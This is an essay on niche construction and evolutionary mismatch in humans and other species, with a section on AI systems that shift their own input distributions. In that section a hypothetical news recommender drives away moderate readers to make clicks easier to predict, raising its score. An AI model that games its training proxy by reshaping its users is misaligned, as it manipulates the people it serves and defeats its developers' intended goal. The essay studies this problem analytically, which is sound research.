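# Niche construction and self-made distribution shift in humans and AI systems

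## Environments, proxies and what it means for a drive to misfire

Niche construction is the process by which organisms modify their own or each other's selective environments through their activities and choices. A selective environment is whatever in an organism's surroundings affects which individuals leave more descendants. Birds modify theirs by building nests, and plants by changing the chemistry of the soil. People do it with clothes, fields, drains and cities, on a far larger scale than any other species. The Oxford biologist John Odling-Smee coined the term. Laland, Matthews and Feldman (2016), in *An introduction to niche construction theory*, also credit him with first arguing that niche construction is an evolutionary process in its own right, a claim that biologists still dispute.

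Human bodies and appetites evolved in surroundings quite unlike modern towns, which people built themselves. Some researchers think many human drives (evolved tendencies to seek things such as sugar, company or sex) therefore no longer do what they evolved to do. Others think people mostly build places that suit them. A similar worry applies to artificial intelligence (AI). Training gives a system tendencies that work in one range of situations, but a capable system might change the world enough that it faces a different range.

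### Sweetness as a proxy

Natural selection changes the make-up of a population over time when individuals differ, offspring take after their parents, and some variants leave more offspring than others. Fitness is expected reproductive success, so an animal that has many young by luck is no fitter for it. Counting offspring is not quite enough to measure fitness, either. Fromhage and Houston (2022), in *Biological adaptation in light of the Lewontin–Williams (a)symmetry*, weight each offspring by its expected contribution to the future gene pool, so a parent with fewer but hardier young can be fitter than one with more.

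Fitness is the *target* of natural selection, meaning what the process favours. An ape reaching for a fig cannot measure its own expected contribution to the future gene pool, but it can taste whether the fig is sweet. Sweetness is a *proxy*, something an agent pursues that tracked the target in the environment where the pursuit developed.

*The Human Sweet Tooth* gives the usual explanation of why this proxy worked. Sugar carries calories, animals can detect it easily, and sweet things in nature are rarely poisonous. Most newborn mammals, including human babies, prefer sweetness, according to *Genetic and Environmental Influences on Sweet Taste Liking and Related Traits*. *Determinants of Sweetness Preference* treats the energy explanation as only a hypothesis, which seems right because we can't repeat the evolution of taste to test it.

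Other species offer a partial check. Cats live on meat and show no preference for sugar, which *Pseudogenization of a Sweet-Receptor Gene Accounts for Cats' Indifference toward Sugar* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2005) attributes to a sweet-receptor gene that no longer works. The same gene broke independently in several other lineages of strict meat-eaters, but diet alone cannot explain the loss, because *A Matter of Taste* notes that the Canadian otter and the ferret, also carnivores, still have an intact copy. Birds are perhaps the best evidence that a liking for sugar evolves where sugar is useful. Their ancestors, carnivorous dinosaurs, had little use for sugar, and birds lack the usual mammalian sweet receptor. Yet hummingbirds, which live on nectar, strongly prefer sugar, and *The avian taste system* links the return of this preference to mutations in a different receptor, the one for savoury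 taste.

Sweetness works as a proxy for energy only while the two go together, and people have separated them. *Disrupting the Gut–Brain Axis* describes how non-caloric sweeteners provide the taste without the calories. Ethylene glycol, an antifreeze, is sweet but poisonous, and it kills dogs. In both cases the tongue works as it always did. A drive *misfires* when the agent obtains the proxy but the target no longer comes with it.

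A taste for sweetness is useful to an animal only if sweetness indicates energy and extra energy helps the animal survive and breed. Artificial sweeteners break the first link. A full refrigerator weakens only the second, because the cake in it does contain calories but the person eating it has already had enough.

### Does the organism fit the environment, or the other way round?

An older view of evolution treats the environment as given and the organism as what changes. The evolutionary biologist George Williams wrote in 1992 (quoted in Fromhage and Houston), "Adaptation is always asymmetrical; organisms adapt to their environment, never vice versa."

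The biologist Richard Lewontin had attacked this picture nine years earlier, in an essay he later reprinted in a book with the ecologist Richard Levins. In *The Organism as the Subject and Object of Evolution*, Levins and Lewontin (1983) compare the older view to cutting a key for a lock that already exists. Their first objection is that nobody can describe the lock in advance. Ecologists describe a bird's niche by listing what the bird eats, where it nests and how it courts, so it is hard to see how the niche could have existed before the bird. Their second objection is that organisms help to make their environments, both by altering their surroundings and by determining which features matter. The stones under a tree are part of a thrush's environment because the thrush breaks snail shells on them, but they are not part of the environment of a woodpecker in the same tree.

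Lewontin condensed the disagreement into two pairs of differential equations. The older picture, as he saw it, is:

dO/dt = f(O, E)

dE/dt = g(E)

Here O is the state of the organism, E is the state of its environment and t is time, so dO/dt and dE/dt are the rates at which organism and environment change. The function f describes how the organism evolves, given its own present state and that of the environment. The function g describes how the environment changes, and in this pair it depends on the environment alone: weather, geology and so on run their course whatever the organism does. His replacement is:

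dO/dt = f(O, E)

dE/dt = g(O, E)

The only difference is the O inside g, but it couples the two equations, so we can no longer work out the history of the environment first and then ask how the organism responded. Levins and Lewontin illustrate this with the sea lion, whose ancestor was a land carnivore. At first, water was a marginal part of the ancestor's life. A slight change in the animal led it to spend more of its energy in the water, which shifted selection on the shape of its limbs, and the altered limbs made its life still more aquatic.

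Fromhage and Houston reply that the first pair of equations is a caricature. Darwin published a book in 1881 on earthworms and the soil they shape, and they doubt that evolutionists before Lewontin had overlooked the influence of organisms on their selective environment. They also think the symmetry of the second pair is misleading, because natural selection appears only in f, where it accumulates changes that raise fitness. There is no comparable process in g that makes the environment suit the organism better.

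Lewontin's formal point and Williams's both still hold, because an environment can depend heavily on what its inhabitants do without getting any better for them. Tanaka, Godfrey-Smith and Kerr (2021), in *The dual landscape model of adaptation and niche construction*, work through examples that share the coupled form of Lewontin's second pair of equations but have quite different outcomes. In one, a pathogen evolves to escape the immune memory of its hosts, the hosts acquire memory of the new strain, and the pathogen has to move again. They liken this to climbing a hill of gravel that gives way at every step. In another, bacteria break down a toxin, their surroundings improve, and the system settles at an equilibrium with the environment as clean as the model allows. Whether a species will make its own life easier or harder therefore depends on the particular g, not on the coupled form alone.

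### The beaver's dam

A beaver that dams a stream creates a lake, changes the flow of the river and alters which plants grow along the banks. The dam affects its builder's fitness, and so the spread of genes involved in dam-building. Laland and colleagues stress that life in and around a lake also changes selection on other beaver traits, from social behaviour to vulnerability to disease.

Laland and colleagues give two conditions for calling something niche construction: the organism must significantly modify environmental conditions, and the modification must influence selection on some organism, which may be the builder or another species. *Evolution by* niche construction requires a third condition, an evolutionary response. Because every breath alters the air a little, researchers must judge which modifications are significant. Relocation also counts as niche construction, because an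 animal that migrates exposes itself to new conditions, just as one that digs does.

The dam, the lake and the lodge can outlast the beavers that built them. Later generations are born beside the lake and face the selection pressures it creates. *Ecological inheritance* is the modified environment that one generation leaves to the next. Unlike genes, which pass from parent to offspring, a modified environment passes to whatever organisms live in it.

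Laland and Brown (2006), in *Niche Construction, Human Behavior, and the Adaptive-Lag Hypothesis*, distinguish two ways organisms can affect selection by changing their environment or leaving it. Niche construction is *counteractive* when it cancels an earlier change in selection and *inceptive* when it starts a new selection pressure. In the standard example of the counteractive kind, the climate turns cold, people put on furs, and selection for cold-resistant bodies weakens. Damming a free-running stream is inceptive for any beaver trait that matters more in still, deep water. Repairing the dam after a flood is counteractive, because it restores the conditions the colony had before.

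The same act can cancel an environmental change for one trait and create one for another. Clothes protect the body from cold, but they also block the sun, so covered skin doesn't tan and burns more easily when it is later exposed on a beach.

### Mismatch and adaptive lag

*Mismatch* occurs when a changed environment keeps a trait from producing the effect for which it was selected. This definition follows *A teleofunctional account of evolutionary mismatch* (Cofnas, 2016), which also sorts mismatches into four types according to where the trait fails. A trait's "selected effect" is the effect that explains why selection spread or kept it. For example, the selected effect of a moth's speckled wings on speckled bark is concealment. When factory smoke killed the lichen on English trees and exposed the dark bark, the pale moths still grew the same wings, but the wings no longer hid them.

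An earlier definition, by Elisabeth Lloyd and colleagues, counts only harmful cases as mismatch. Cofnas objects that researchers should find out whether a mismatch is harmful rather than settle it by definition. If mice with mechanisms for escaping cats live on an island without cats, those mechanisms go unused. He counts this as a mismatch, even though the mice are better off. Fromhage and Houston make a related point about beavers. If people filled the landscape with ready-made dams, the beavers might well thrive, but their dam-building ability would be useless, and selection would start to remove it if it reduced their fitness. Arguments about modern life often confuse how well a population is doing with how well its traits fit its surroundings.

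Cofnas's definition still leaves some room for disagreement about what the selected effect was. If the taste for sweetness was selected for obtaining energy, a sugary drink produces that effect and there is no mismatch, however ill the drinker becomes. There is a mismatch if the taste was selected for obtaining energy in amounts that help an animal survive and breed. This second description seems closer to what people mean when they say that the sweet tooth misfires, but it needs to be justified.

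*Adaptive lag* is the delay between a change in selection pressures and the evolutionary response to it. Laland and Brown point out that every species has some lag, since evolution takes generations. They imagine human ancestors exposed to bouts of heat and cold. If these people had no fires, caves or clothes, each swing would select for different bodies, and their bodies would always trail behind the weather. Fires, caves and clothes keep the temperature people feel much steadier, so selection has less to act on and the lag is small. Lag and mismatch usually occur together, but not always. The mice without cats, for example, have a mismatch even if no selection pressure favors changing them.

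### Trained systems, and shifts of their own making

Machine learning has close counterparts for most of these terms. In training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts a system's internal numbers so that its outputs score better on examples. The *training distribution* is the range of situations in those examples and how often each occurs. A *trained disposition* is a tendency to behave in a certain way that a system acquires through training, whether or not the system has a mind. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the situations a system was trained on and those it meets later.

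The target is less straightforward for AI systems than in biology. Natural selection has no designer, so its target is whatever it favours. For an AI developer, the target is the intended behaviour, and the score is a stand-in for it. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* explains why such stand-ins fall short in human institutions, and much of the explanation also applies to AI. People who set measures have limited time and resources and cannot wait for long-term outcomes. Journal editors, for example, would like to know whether a study will replicate, but they have to decide whether to accept it before they can find out. An AI system can therefore go wrong in two ways. The score may depart from what the developer wanted, and the system may come to pursue something that accompanied a high score only in training.

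A distribution shift can come from outside a system or from the system itself. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, give the example of a crash-prediction program trained on summer data. In winter it encounters snowy roads, a shift it did not cause. But suppose the program warns drivers of imminent collisions and they brake. The predicted crashes then don't happen, and the program's own warnings have made the roads it monitors differ from its training data. This is a *self-induced distribution shift*, which Krueger and colleagues call auto-induced. They add that such shifts are not inherently bad, and this one is the purpose of the program.

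A self-induced shift can be a *by-product* of a system's behaviour or a *proxy-directed* change, in which the system alters its surroundings in a certain way because the alteration satisfies the proxy. Suppose developers score a news recommender on how accurately it predicts clicks, and it shows inflammatory stories that make moderate readers drift away. Their departure is a by-product if the system favoured those stories only because its current readers click on them predictably. It is proxy-directed if training strengthened the system's tendency to show them because readers without moderate views are easier to predict, so that losing the moderates raised the score. The readership ends up the same in both cases, and the difference is whether the system would still have learned to behave this way if losing those readers had not affected its score.

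Krueger and colleagues call an incentive *present* when some behaviour would improve performance, *revealed* when the learner would pick up that behaviour given enough capacity and training, and *pursued* when the learner does pick it up. A proxy-directed shift requires a pursued incentive. Hiding the incentive from the learner does not rule out shifts that are by-products, which require no incentive, because a system with no incentive to change its users also has no incentive to avoid changing them.

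Organisms change their environments both as a by-product of what they do and to satisfy their preferences. Some desert snails eat lichens that grow inside rock, which generates soil that supports an ecosystem, although Laland and colleagues do not regard the soil-making as an adaptation. When people first crowded into towns, they unintentionally exposed themselves to measles, smallpox and typhoid. Sweet shops, by contrast, exist because people like sweet things.

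Changes that are by-products have no particular aim, and some will happen to help. Changes directed at a proxy push steadily towards more of it, which is fine as long as the proxy still brings the target with it. But the agent has no reason of its own to preserve that connection, and the more power it has over its surroundings, the further it can go in obtaining the proxy without the target. It is an empirical question whether people built the conditions in which their own drives misfire, and whether capable AI systems, acting on the dispositions that training gave them, would do the same.

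## Niche construction theory, its evidence and its critics

Several scientists had the idea of niche construction before anyone built a theory on it. In *Niche Construction*, the book that brought the theory together, Odling-Smee, Laland and Feldman (2003) think the physicist Erwin Schrödinger may have been the first to state it clearly, in a 1956 lecture at Cambridge. A few years later the developmental biologist Conrad Waddington described much the same process, which he called "the exploitive system", and complained that evolutionary theory left it out. Ernst Mayr wrote in 1963 that a move into a new niche almost always starts with a change in behaviour, and that the body changes later. Neither Waddington's remark nor Mayr's led to much research.

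George Gaylord Simpson and Theodosius Dobzhansky, who helped found the modern synthesis (the merger of Darwin's theory with genetics), thought that almost no animal except man controlled its environment to any significant degree. In *Seven Reasons (Not) to Neglect Niche Construction*, Laland and Sterelny (2006) reply that nearly all of the roughly 9,500 known species of ants and 2,000 of termites make some kind of nest, as do most of the 9,000 or more species of birds. These counts show that many other animals build, but not that building changed their evolution, which is much harder to demonstrate.

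Richard Lewontin's essays of the 1970s and 1980s put the idea into general form, but his coupled equations don't specify what the organism does to its environment or how long the effect lasts. According to Odling-Smee and colleagues, even biologists who agreed with him weren't sure what to do next. In 1988, John Odling-Smee introduced the concept of ecological inheritance, which gave modellers a definite quantity in the environment to follow from one generation to the next.

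A change to the environment must persist to affect evolution, either because organisms keep remaking it or because it accumulates. A spider's web may last only a day, but the spider and its offspring keep rebuilding it, so a web is nearly always present to influence selection. Earthworms' changes to the soil accumulate. In temperate grassland they can eat up to 90 tons of soil per hectare per year, and worms today live in soil that their remote ancestors altered. Earthworms descend from aquatic animals and still have kidneys suited to fresh water. Odling-Smee and colleagues attribute this to the worms' tunnelling and mucus, which solve a water-balance problem that would otherwise have selected for a land animal's kidneys.

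### Two genes and a resource

Laland, Odling-Smee and Feldman (1996), in *The evolutionary consequences of niche construction*, turned the idea into a population-genetic model with two loci, or places on the chromosomes where a gene sits. *Niche Construction* (1996), a short article that preceded the book of the same name, uses earthworms to explain the reasoning. One gene influences how much a worm processes the soil, which changes the amount of some resource, such as topsoil. The amount of topsoil then determines which version of a second gene does better. This second gene might affect the worm's skin or how much mucus it secretes. The first gene therefore affects selection on the second through the soil, even if the two don't interact inside the worm.

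The same three authors give the equations in a later paper, *Cultural niche construction and human evolution* (2001), where a socially learned habit takes the place of the first gene. If children copy their parents without bias and nothing else selects on either trait, this version behaves exactly like the genetic one. In its simpler form the resource R is an average:

R = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / n

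Here x₁ to xₙ are the proportions of the population that carried out the activity in each of the last n generations, including the present one. R therefore ranges from 0, if nobody did it in any of those generations, to 1, if everybody did it in every one.

The second gene comes in two versions, A and a, and each individual carries two copies. The resource adds the following amounts to fitness:

- two copies of A: εR
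- one of each: ε√(R(1 − R))
- two copies of a: ε(1 − R)

ε sets how strongly the resource affects selection. Here it is positive, so abundant resource favours A. When R is 0.5, all three expressions equal 0.5ε and the resource has no effect on which version spreads. When R is 0.8, they are 0.8ε, 0.4ε and 0.2ε, so version A spreads. When R is 0.2, the order reverses and version a spreads. Even a large change in R leaves the direction of selection the same unless R crosses 0.5.

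Suppose that n is 10 and that every worm has processed soil for at least ten generations, so that R is 1. Selection then turns sharply against soil-processing, and all the worms stop at once. In the first idle generation, the average still includes nine active generations, so R is 0.9. It falls by 0.1 each generation after that. The last column of the table follows the second gene, starting from equal numbers of A and a, with random mating, no other selection, and ε at 0.3, a value that Laland and colleagues use in their illustrations.

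| Idle generation | Resource R | Version favoured | Share of A afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | A | 53% |
| 2 | 0.8 | A | 55% |
| 3 | 0.7 | A | 56% |
| 4 | 0.6 | A | 57% |
| 5 | 0.5 | neither | 57% |
| 6 | 0.4 | a | 56% |
| 7 | 0.3 | a | 55% |
| 8 | 0.2 | a | 53% |
| 9 | 0.1 | a | 50% |
| 10 | 0.0 | a | 47% |

A keeps spreading for four generations after the activity that favoured it has ended. Selection on A reverses only in the sixth idle generation, and A does not become rarer than it was at the start until the tenth. This delay is evolutionary *momentum*. If the resource depended only on the present generation, R would have dropped to zero and A would have begun to decline immediately.

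At every step, the second gene responds to the selection that the resource imposes on it at that moment, so "momentum" here does not mean that a gene keeps spreading against selection. Selection on the first gene reversed early, but the soil took several generations to change in response.

*Inertia* is the delay in the other direction. If worms that have never processed soil all begin to do so, R climbs by a tenth each generation, and selection starts to favour A only in the sixth. Until then, A is still at a disadvantage. Laland and colleagues found that when a habit spreads slowly, A can fall below one copy in ten million before selection favours it. A can recover from that in the model, but a small population would probably have lost it altogether. Advocates also use "inertia" for a related effect, in which a population at an equilibrium needs more time, or unusually strong selection,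 to leave it.

A plain average over ten generations is artificial, since real soil doesn't forget a generation's work on a fixed date. Laland, Odling-Smee and Feldman (1999), in *Evolutionary consequences of niche construction and their implications for ecology*, extended the model to a resource that also has its own sources of renewal and loss. When the activity adds to the resource, the rule is:

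R(now) = k₁ × R(one generation ago) + k₂x + k₃

The constant k₁ is the fraction of the old resource that survives each generation, k₂ is the amount the activity adds when everyone does it, x is the share of the population now doing it, and k₃ is the amount that arrives regardless of the activity. The three constants sum to 1. If nine tenths of the resource survives (k₁ = 0.9), the activity supplies the rest (k₂ = 0.1), and everyone stops when R is 1, the resource drops below one half in the seventh generation. If only half survives, it drops below one half in the second. The lag is therefore longer when the alteration is more durable, so a species that works in stone will leave a longer lag than one that works in leaves.

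The term k₃ partly supports Simpson and Dobzhansky. With k₁ at 0.8, k₂ at 0.05 and k₃ at 0.15, the resource settles at 0.75 even if no organism contributes to it, and selection never reverses, whatever the population does. Some activities are too weak to matter. *Niche construction in quantitative traits* extends the approach to traits that vary by degrees, such as body size, and again gives recent generations more weight than distant ones.

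Human farming shows why the resource needs its own variable. Kwa-speaking yam growers in West Africa cleared rainforest, which left more standing water for malarial mosquitoes to breed in. More malaria meant stronger selection for the sickle-cell allele, a version of the haemoglobin gene that protects people who carry one copy and causes disease in those with two. Laland and colleagues note that a plot of yam-growing against the frequency of the allele would not show a clear relationship. Selection for the allele probably depends on the amount of standing water, which rainfall also affects.

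Replacing the first gene with a learned habit makes one large difference, because people can prefer one habit to another for reasons that have little to do with fitness. In the model, a strong enough bias in what children copy can spread a habit through the whole population even while natural selection favours the alternative. In Laland and colleagues' example, the two habits have fitnesses of 1.1 and 0.9, but the fitter one can disappear because only a quarter of children adopt it when their parents differ. Learned habits also usually spread faster than genes, so the resource changes and the genetic response begins sooner. Laland and Brown rely partly on this flexibility when they argue that human adaptive lag is small, but in the model culture can also move a population away from what selection favours.

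### A process, or a product of selection?

Richard Dawkins had already offered another account of beaver dams in *The Extended Phenotype* (1982), where he argued that a gene's effects can extend beyond the body of the animal that carries it. A dam is an effect of beaver genes just as teeth are, and it evolves in the same way, because genes for better dams leave more copies of themselves. On this view, biologists need no new theory to explain the things animals build.

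Advocates of niche construction accept this account of how dam-building evolved but consider it too narrow. It covers how the dam affects selection on the genes for building dams, but leaves out everything else the dam selects for. It also leaves out constructions that no particular gene was selected to produce. For example, the woodpecker finch of the Galápagos learns to dig insects out of bark with a cactus spine. Odling-Smee and colleagues suggest that this learned skill created selection for a beak that can handle tools, rather than the long, sharp beak an ordinary woodpecker needs.

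Dawkins wrote in 2004 that the phrase "niche construction" "should be abandoned forthwith". *Niche Markets* (Manning and Godfray, 2004) reviewed the 2003 book as "a work of advocacy" and called its claim that evolutionary theory needed reformulation bold. The most useful document in the dispute is *The Niche Construction Perspective* (Scott-Phillips, Laland and colleagues, 2014), which sets out both positions on each point, with Kevin Laland defending the theory and four sceptics opposing him.

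Advocates and sceptics of niche construction theory agree on more than the tone of their earlier exchanges suggests. Both accept that organisms change their environments, often with large consequences for evolution. Biologists studied many such cases long before the term "niche construction" existed, and Laland accepts that standard theory can in principle explain any of them. The two sides disagree over whether niche construction is itself an evolutionary process. Sceptics define an evolutionary process as one that changes gene frequencies in a population, and they count four: natural selection, mutation, migration and genetic drift (change by chance). They argue that niche construction changes gene frequencies only by altering what selection favours, just as a change of climate does, and biologists don't call a change of climate an evolutionary process.

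Both sides use the evolution of lactose digestion in adults as an example. Most mammals, and many people, lose the ability to digest lactose, the sugar in milk, after infancy, but keeping it is common in populations with a long history of dairying. Sceptics say that dairying put milk into the adult diet, which gave an advantage to people who could digest it, and natural selection then spread the relevant gene variants. Laland replies that this account reduces dairying, the cause of the change, to a background condition. People took up dairying as a practice, not because a gene for it was spreading, and it changed what selection favoured even in societies where most adults could not digest milk.

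Laland adds that biologists working with the standard account long believed that the ability to digest milk as adults spread before dairying, and that researchers sympathetic to niche construction corrected the order. The sceptics answer that a wrong guess made within a framework does not refute the framework, and that the standard account explains the corrected order equally well. They seem right, but the episode is still some evidence for Laland's more modest claim that people who expect organisms to change the selection acting on them are quicker to look for it.

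A deeper objection is that natural selection produced the beaver's urge to build, so construction is a product of selection and not a separate cause. Odling-Smee and colleagues reply that earlier organisms had partly made the environment that selected for building, and that this was true all the way back to the first living things. This defeats the claim that selection came first, but it doesn't show that selection and construction are causes of the same kind. In the two-locus model, selection does all the sorting of genes, and the resource only affects which genes are favoured.

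Laland's case rests on defining an evolutionary process broadly, as anything that systematically biases the direction of selection. He thinks niche construction does this in a way that weather does not, because genes and learning guide it. The model gives him some support. Two populations with the same genes and habits today can evolve in opposite directions if their ancestors left them different amounts of the resource, so a biologist who wants to predict their evolution has to track the environment as well as the genes. Whether that makes niche construction a "process" seems to me largely a question of definition.

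The two views of the human case don't depend on that word, because they require only that people change the conditions their traits evolved in and that some of the changes last. Both sides accept these points. The same paper also contains a disagreement that matters much more, about whether organisms tend to change their environments in ways that suit them.

The sceptics see no reason why niche construction should generally benefit the constructor. Like Fromhage and Houston, they find no process comparable to natural selection that filters environments. Parasites that compete for a host's resources, for example, may kill it sooner and so destroy their own environment. Laland accepts that construction sometimes lowers fitness, but argues that it must raise the constructor's fitness on average and in the short term, because selection or learning would otherwise eliminate the behaviour. He also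 concedes that effects can build up, so that a behaviour that is useful now does harm several generations later.

The filter in Laland's reply is selection or learning, and both take time. His argument is therefore a good reason to expect old, repeated forms of construction, such as nests and burrows, to suit the animals that make them. It is a much weaker reason to expect the same of a new activity, or of one whose harms appear after the habit has spread.

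### Evidence from the field and the laboratory

There is less direct evidence that niche construction affects evolution than the long lists of nests and burrows might suggest. Laland and colleagues acknowledge in their 2016 introduction to the theory that, for many of the standard examples, nobody has yet shown that the building affected the evolution of the builder or any other species. They do cite some experiments, including one in which adult fish altered their ecosystem in ways that affected which juveniles did well in the next generation. Other evidence comes from genetic comparisons. Aphids cause their host plants to make more cysteine, a nutrient the insects can't produce themselves. Laland and Sterelny report that in *Buchnera*, a bacterium that lives inside aphids, the gene for making cysteine has accumulated disabling mutations, apparently because the bacterium no longer needed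 it.

*Niche construction, sources of selection and trait coevolution* (Laland, Odling-Smee and Endler, 2017) made a prediction that led to a more general test. Organisms that build or choose their surroundings keep producing the same conditions, so selection arising from those conditions should vary less than selection arising from conditions such as rainfall. The paper compares these organisms with a breeder who selects for woollier sheep every year, so that the flock changes steadily in one direction. Selection in the wild is usually more erratic. In a long study of finches on one Galápagos island, for example, selection on body size and beak shape changed several times as conditions changed. Selection arising from constructed conditions should fall somewhere between these two cases.

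Clark, Deffner and colleagues (2020) tested this in a meta-analysis, *Niche construction affects the variability and strength of natural selection*. They compiled more than a thousand published estimates of selection in natural populations and sorted them by whether the source of selection was something organisms had made or chosen. Selection from constructed sources was weaker and varied less from year to year. The evidence that it also varied less from place to place was not as strong.

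Advocates had predicted this result, including three of the study's five authors. It supports the idea that organisms often buffer themselves against their surroundings, but the data come from field studies of existing populations, so they would miss any species that had died out after wrecking its environment. The result also doesn't meet the sceptics' demand for a finding that standard theory could not explain, since any biologist would expect steadier conditions to produce steadier selection.

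A steadier environment does not suit every trait of its builder. Laland and colleagues expect niche construction to help mainly with what matters most to the constructor, and to create new problems elsewhere. A web feeds the spider but also exposes it to birds, and some spiders have since evolved to build dummy spiders as decoys. Selection can therefore be weak on the trait that a construction serves while strong new selection acts on another.

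*Ecological suicide in microbes* (Ratzke, Denk and Gore, 2018) describes a case in which the new difficulty arrived too fast for any such response. The researchers grew *Paenibacillus*, a soil bacterium, in the laboratory. As the bacteria fed and multiplied, they made their medium so acidic that the whole population died. Denser populations changed the acidity more, so conditions that helped the bacteria grow could drive them to extinction. Antibiotics could save the population by slowing its growth. The researchers found the same pattern in a wide variety of other microbes.

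In a laboratory culture, neither the acid nor the bacteria can leave. In open soil, water might carry the acid away, or some of the cells might survive at a distance. The experiment shows that organisms can destroy themselves this way even when they were growing well until shortly before the end, but it doesn't show how often this happens in nature.

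## The case that people have outbuilt their evolved drives

In the 1960s the psychologist John Bowlby coined the phrase "environment of evolutionary adaptedness" for the surroundings in which a behaviour evolved. According to Griffiths and Bourrat (2023), in *Integrating evolutionary, developmental and physiological mismatch*, he thought it fairly certain that no civilised person still lived in the surroundings for which human behaviour had evolved. In the 1950s the geneticist James Neel had similarly argued that fatty, salty diets were putting new selection pressures on human metabolism.

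Human ancestors lived in many places and times, although Bowlby's phrase "environment of evolutionary adaptedness" seems to refer to only one. Longman and Shaw (2025), in *Homo sapiens, industrialisation and the environmental mismatch hypothesis*, list deserts, high mountains, the Arctic and tropical rainforest among the habitats of early *Homo sapiens* alone. Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, two founders of evolutionary psychology, therefore defined the term as a statistical summary of the conditions that ancestors met, weighted by how often they met them and how much each condition affected fitness. Selection favours psychological mechanisms that do well on average across those conditions, so a mechanism can rely on any regularity that nearly always held.

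Most people's aversion to sex with a sibling seems to rely on such a regularity. Cofnas describes research in which the main cues were growing up in the same household and, for the older child, seeing their own mother care for the younger one as a baby. Among our ancestors, children who met those conditions would usually have been siblings. Siblings separated at birth by adoption often lack the aversion when they meet as adults, and knowing that they are related does little to produce it. They typically do feel it towards the adoptive families they grew up with.

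Under the statistical definition, a mismatch claim is safest when a condition was roughly constant throughout human evolution and has changed recently, with the change documented. Griffiths and Bourrat see little difficulty with such cases, such as the near-disappearance of parasitic worms from human guts in rich countries. Cheap refined sugar is a similar case because no ancestral diet included it, even though those diets varied a great deal.

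### Decades against generations

Yong, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Mismatch, Stress, and Competition*, date agriculture to about 12,000 years ago, industry to about 250 and information technology to about 50. At 25 years per generation, that is 480 generations of farming, ten of industry and two of information technology. They add that farming covers less than 1% of human existence, which is true only if "human" includes much earlier members of the lineage. Farming covers 4% of the roughly 300,000 years that *Homo sapiens* has existed.

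A rough calculation shows how little selection can do in ten generations. If each copy of a gene variant leaves 1% more copies per generation than the alternative does, the variant needs about 920 generations, or 23,000 years, to go from 1% of the population to 99%. With a 10% advantage, which is very strong selection, it needs about 96 generations, or 2,400 years. In the ten generations since industry began, a variant with that 10% advantage would have risen only from 1% to about 2.6%.

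The ability to digest milk as an adult spread within a few thousand years. This is weak evidence against the argument from speed because the change was easy. The body only had to keep producing an enzyme that every infant already makes. Even so, Amatori (2025), in *The Evolutionary Misfit*, notes that the adaptation is still incomplete and geographically uneven. A change to something like appetite, which probably depends on many genes, should take longer.

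Some mismatches never go away. Plants and many microbes capture carbon with an enzyme called RuBisCO, which evolved when the air contained almost no oxygen. Living things then filled the air with oxygen, a waste product that reacts harmfully with the enzyme. Lloyd, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *Evolutionary Mismatch and How To Evaluate It*, point out that RuBisCO has stayed much the same, while other traits evolved to limit the damage.

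The speed of change explains why human genes would lag behind human surroundings, but not in which direction the surroundings have moved. A drive could serve its owner better in unfamiliar conditions than it did before. To conclude that drives misfire, proponents of the mismatch view must also explain why people would change their surroundings in ways that separate the proxy from the target.

### Why the shift would be self-made

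Li, van Vugt and Colarelli (2018), in *The Evolutionary Mismatch Hypothesis*, identify two changes in the environmental inputs to evolved mechanisms. Some inputs now come in unusual quantity or intensity, and others are no longer linked to fitness as they once were. Either change could happen by accident, but trade gives people a motive to cause both.

Suppose someone sells drinks in a town where people like sweetness. She tries several recipes and keeps the ones that sell. Her customers choose by taste, so over many rounds the drinks get sweeter, until any more sweetness would put people off. The nourishment that used to come with sweetness stays in the drink only if it costs her nothing or customers ask for it. If it is expensive and they can't taste it, a rival who leaves it out can charge less. This can happen even if the seller knows nothing about evolution and doesn't want to harm anyone.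 The argument is much weaker where buyers can judge the benefit.

Sceptics of niche construction theory object that nothing sorts environments in the way that natural selection sorts genes, but a market comes close. People try out many versions of their surroundings and keep the ones they will pay for. What they will pay for depends on their drives, and only indirectly on fitness, so the mismatch view expects invention to change the environment in non-random ways. Yong and colleagues suggest that people may be more prone to mismatch than other animals because they keep inventing things to make life easier. The researchers accept that inventions such as supermarkets solve real problems, at least at first.

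Research on animals suggests that a drive can respond to cues far stronger than any found in nature. The Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen showed that animals recognise important objects by a few key features, and that exaggerating those features can strengthen the response. Biologists call the exaggerated version a *supernormal stimulus*. Cofnas adds that an object combining several such features may attract an animal more than almost anything in nature, even if it is not the kind of thing the animal is looking for. Male jewel beetles, for example, prefer certain beer bottles to female beetles because the bottles exaggerate the female's colour, gloss, texture and size. The beetles' ancestors never encountered bottles, so there was no selection against trying to mate with them.

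Cofnas offers the suburban lawn as a supernormal stimulus that people make for themselves, whereas the beetles did not make the bottles. Children who have never seen a tropical savannah tend to pick it from photographs as the best place to live, which some researchers take as a sign of an inherited preference for open grassland with scattered trees. A lawn is greener and more even than any ancestral grassland, and people keep it that way with chemicals, including a herbicide that studies have linked to poorer sperm and more miscarriages. This example is much weaker than the beetle example because children's choices among photographs are weak evidence of an inherited taste, the herbicide may not be the cause of the harm, and Cofnas gives no evidence that people with lawns have fewer children.

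Drives can also attach to single steps of a useful activity. A cat hunts by stalking, pouncing, killing and eating, and each step has its own urge. When researchers shut a cat in a room and supplied live mice one after another, it first hunted and ate them. After several mice it killed without eating, then caught mice and let them go, and finally only stalked them. In the wild, most stalks fail, so a cat needs the urge to stalk far more often than the urge to eat. Because the urges are separate, a toy on a string can satisfy some of them without providing food.

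Cofnas's four types of mismatch are these:

| Type | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Underdevelopment | The trait doesn't develop properly | Reading from a young age makes some genetically susceptible children short-sighted |
| Ineffectiveness | The trait develops but no longer has its effect | Pale moths stand out against soot-darkened bark |
| Misrepresentation | The animal takes one thing for another | A jackdaw reared by a person courts people when it matures |
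| Misresponse | Responses come at the wrong rate, or no longer join up | An apartment cat pounces on string and eats from a dish |

Products that satisfy a drive without providing its old benefit mostly fall under misrepresentation or misresponse. People have also made themselves short-sighted by reading, but this is an unintended side effect. The argument about sellers therefore covers only some of the mismatches that people have created.

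### Mismatched, or merely unwelcome?

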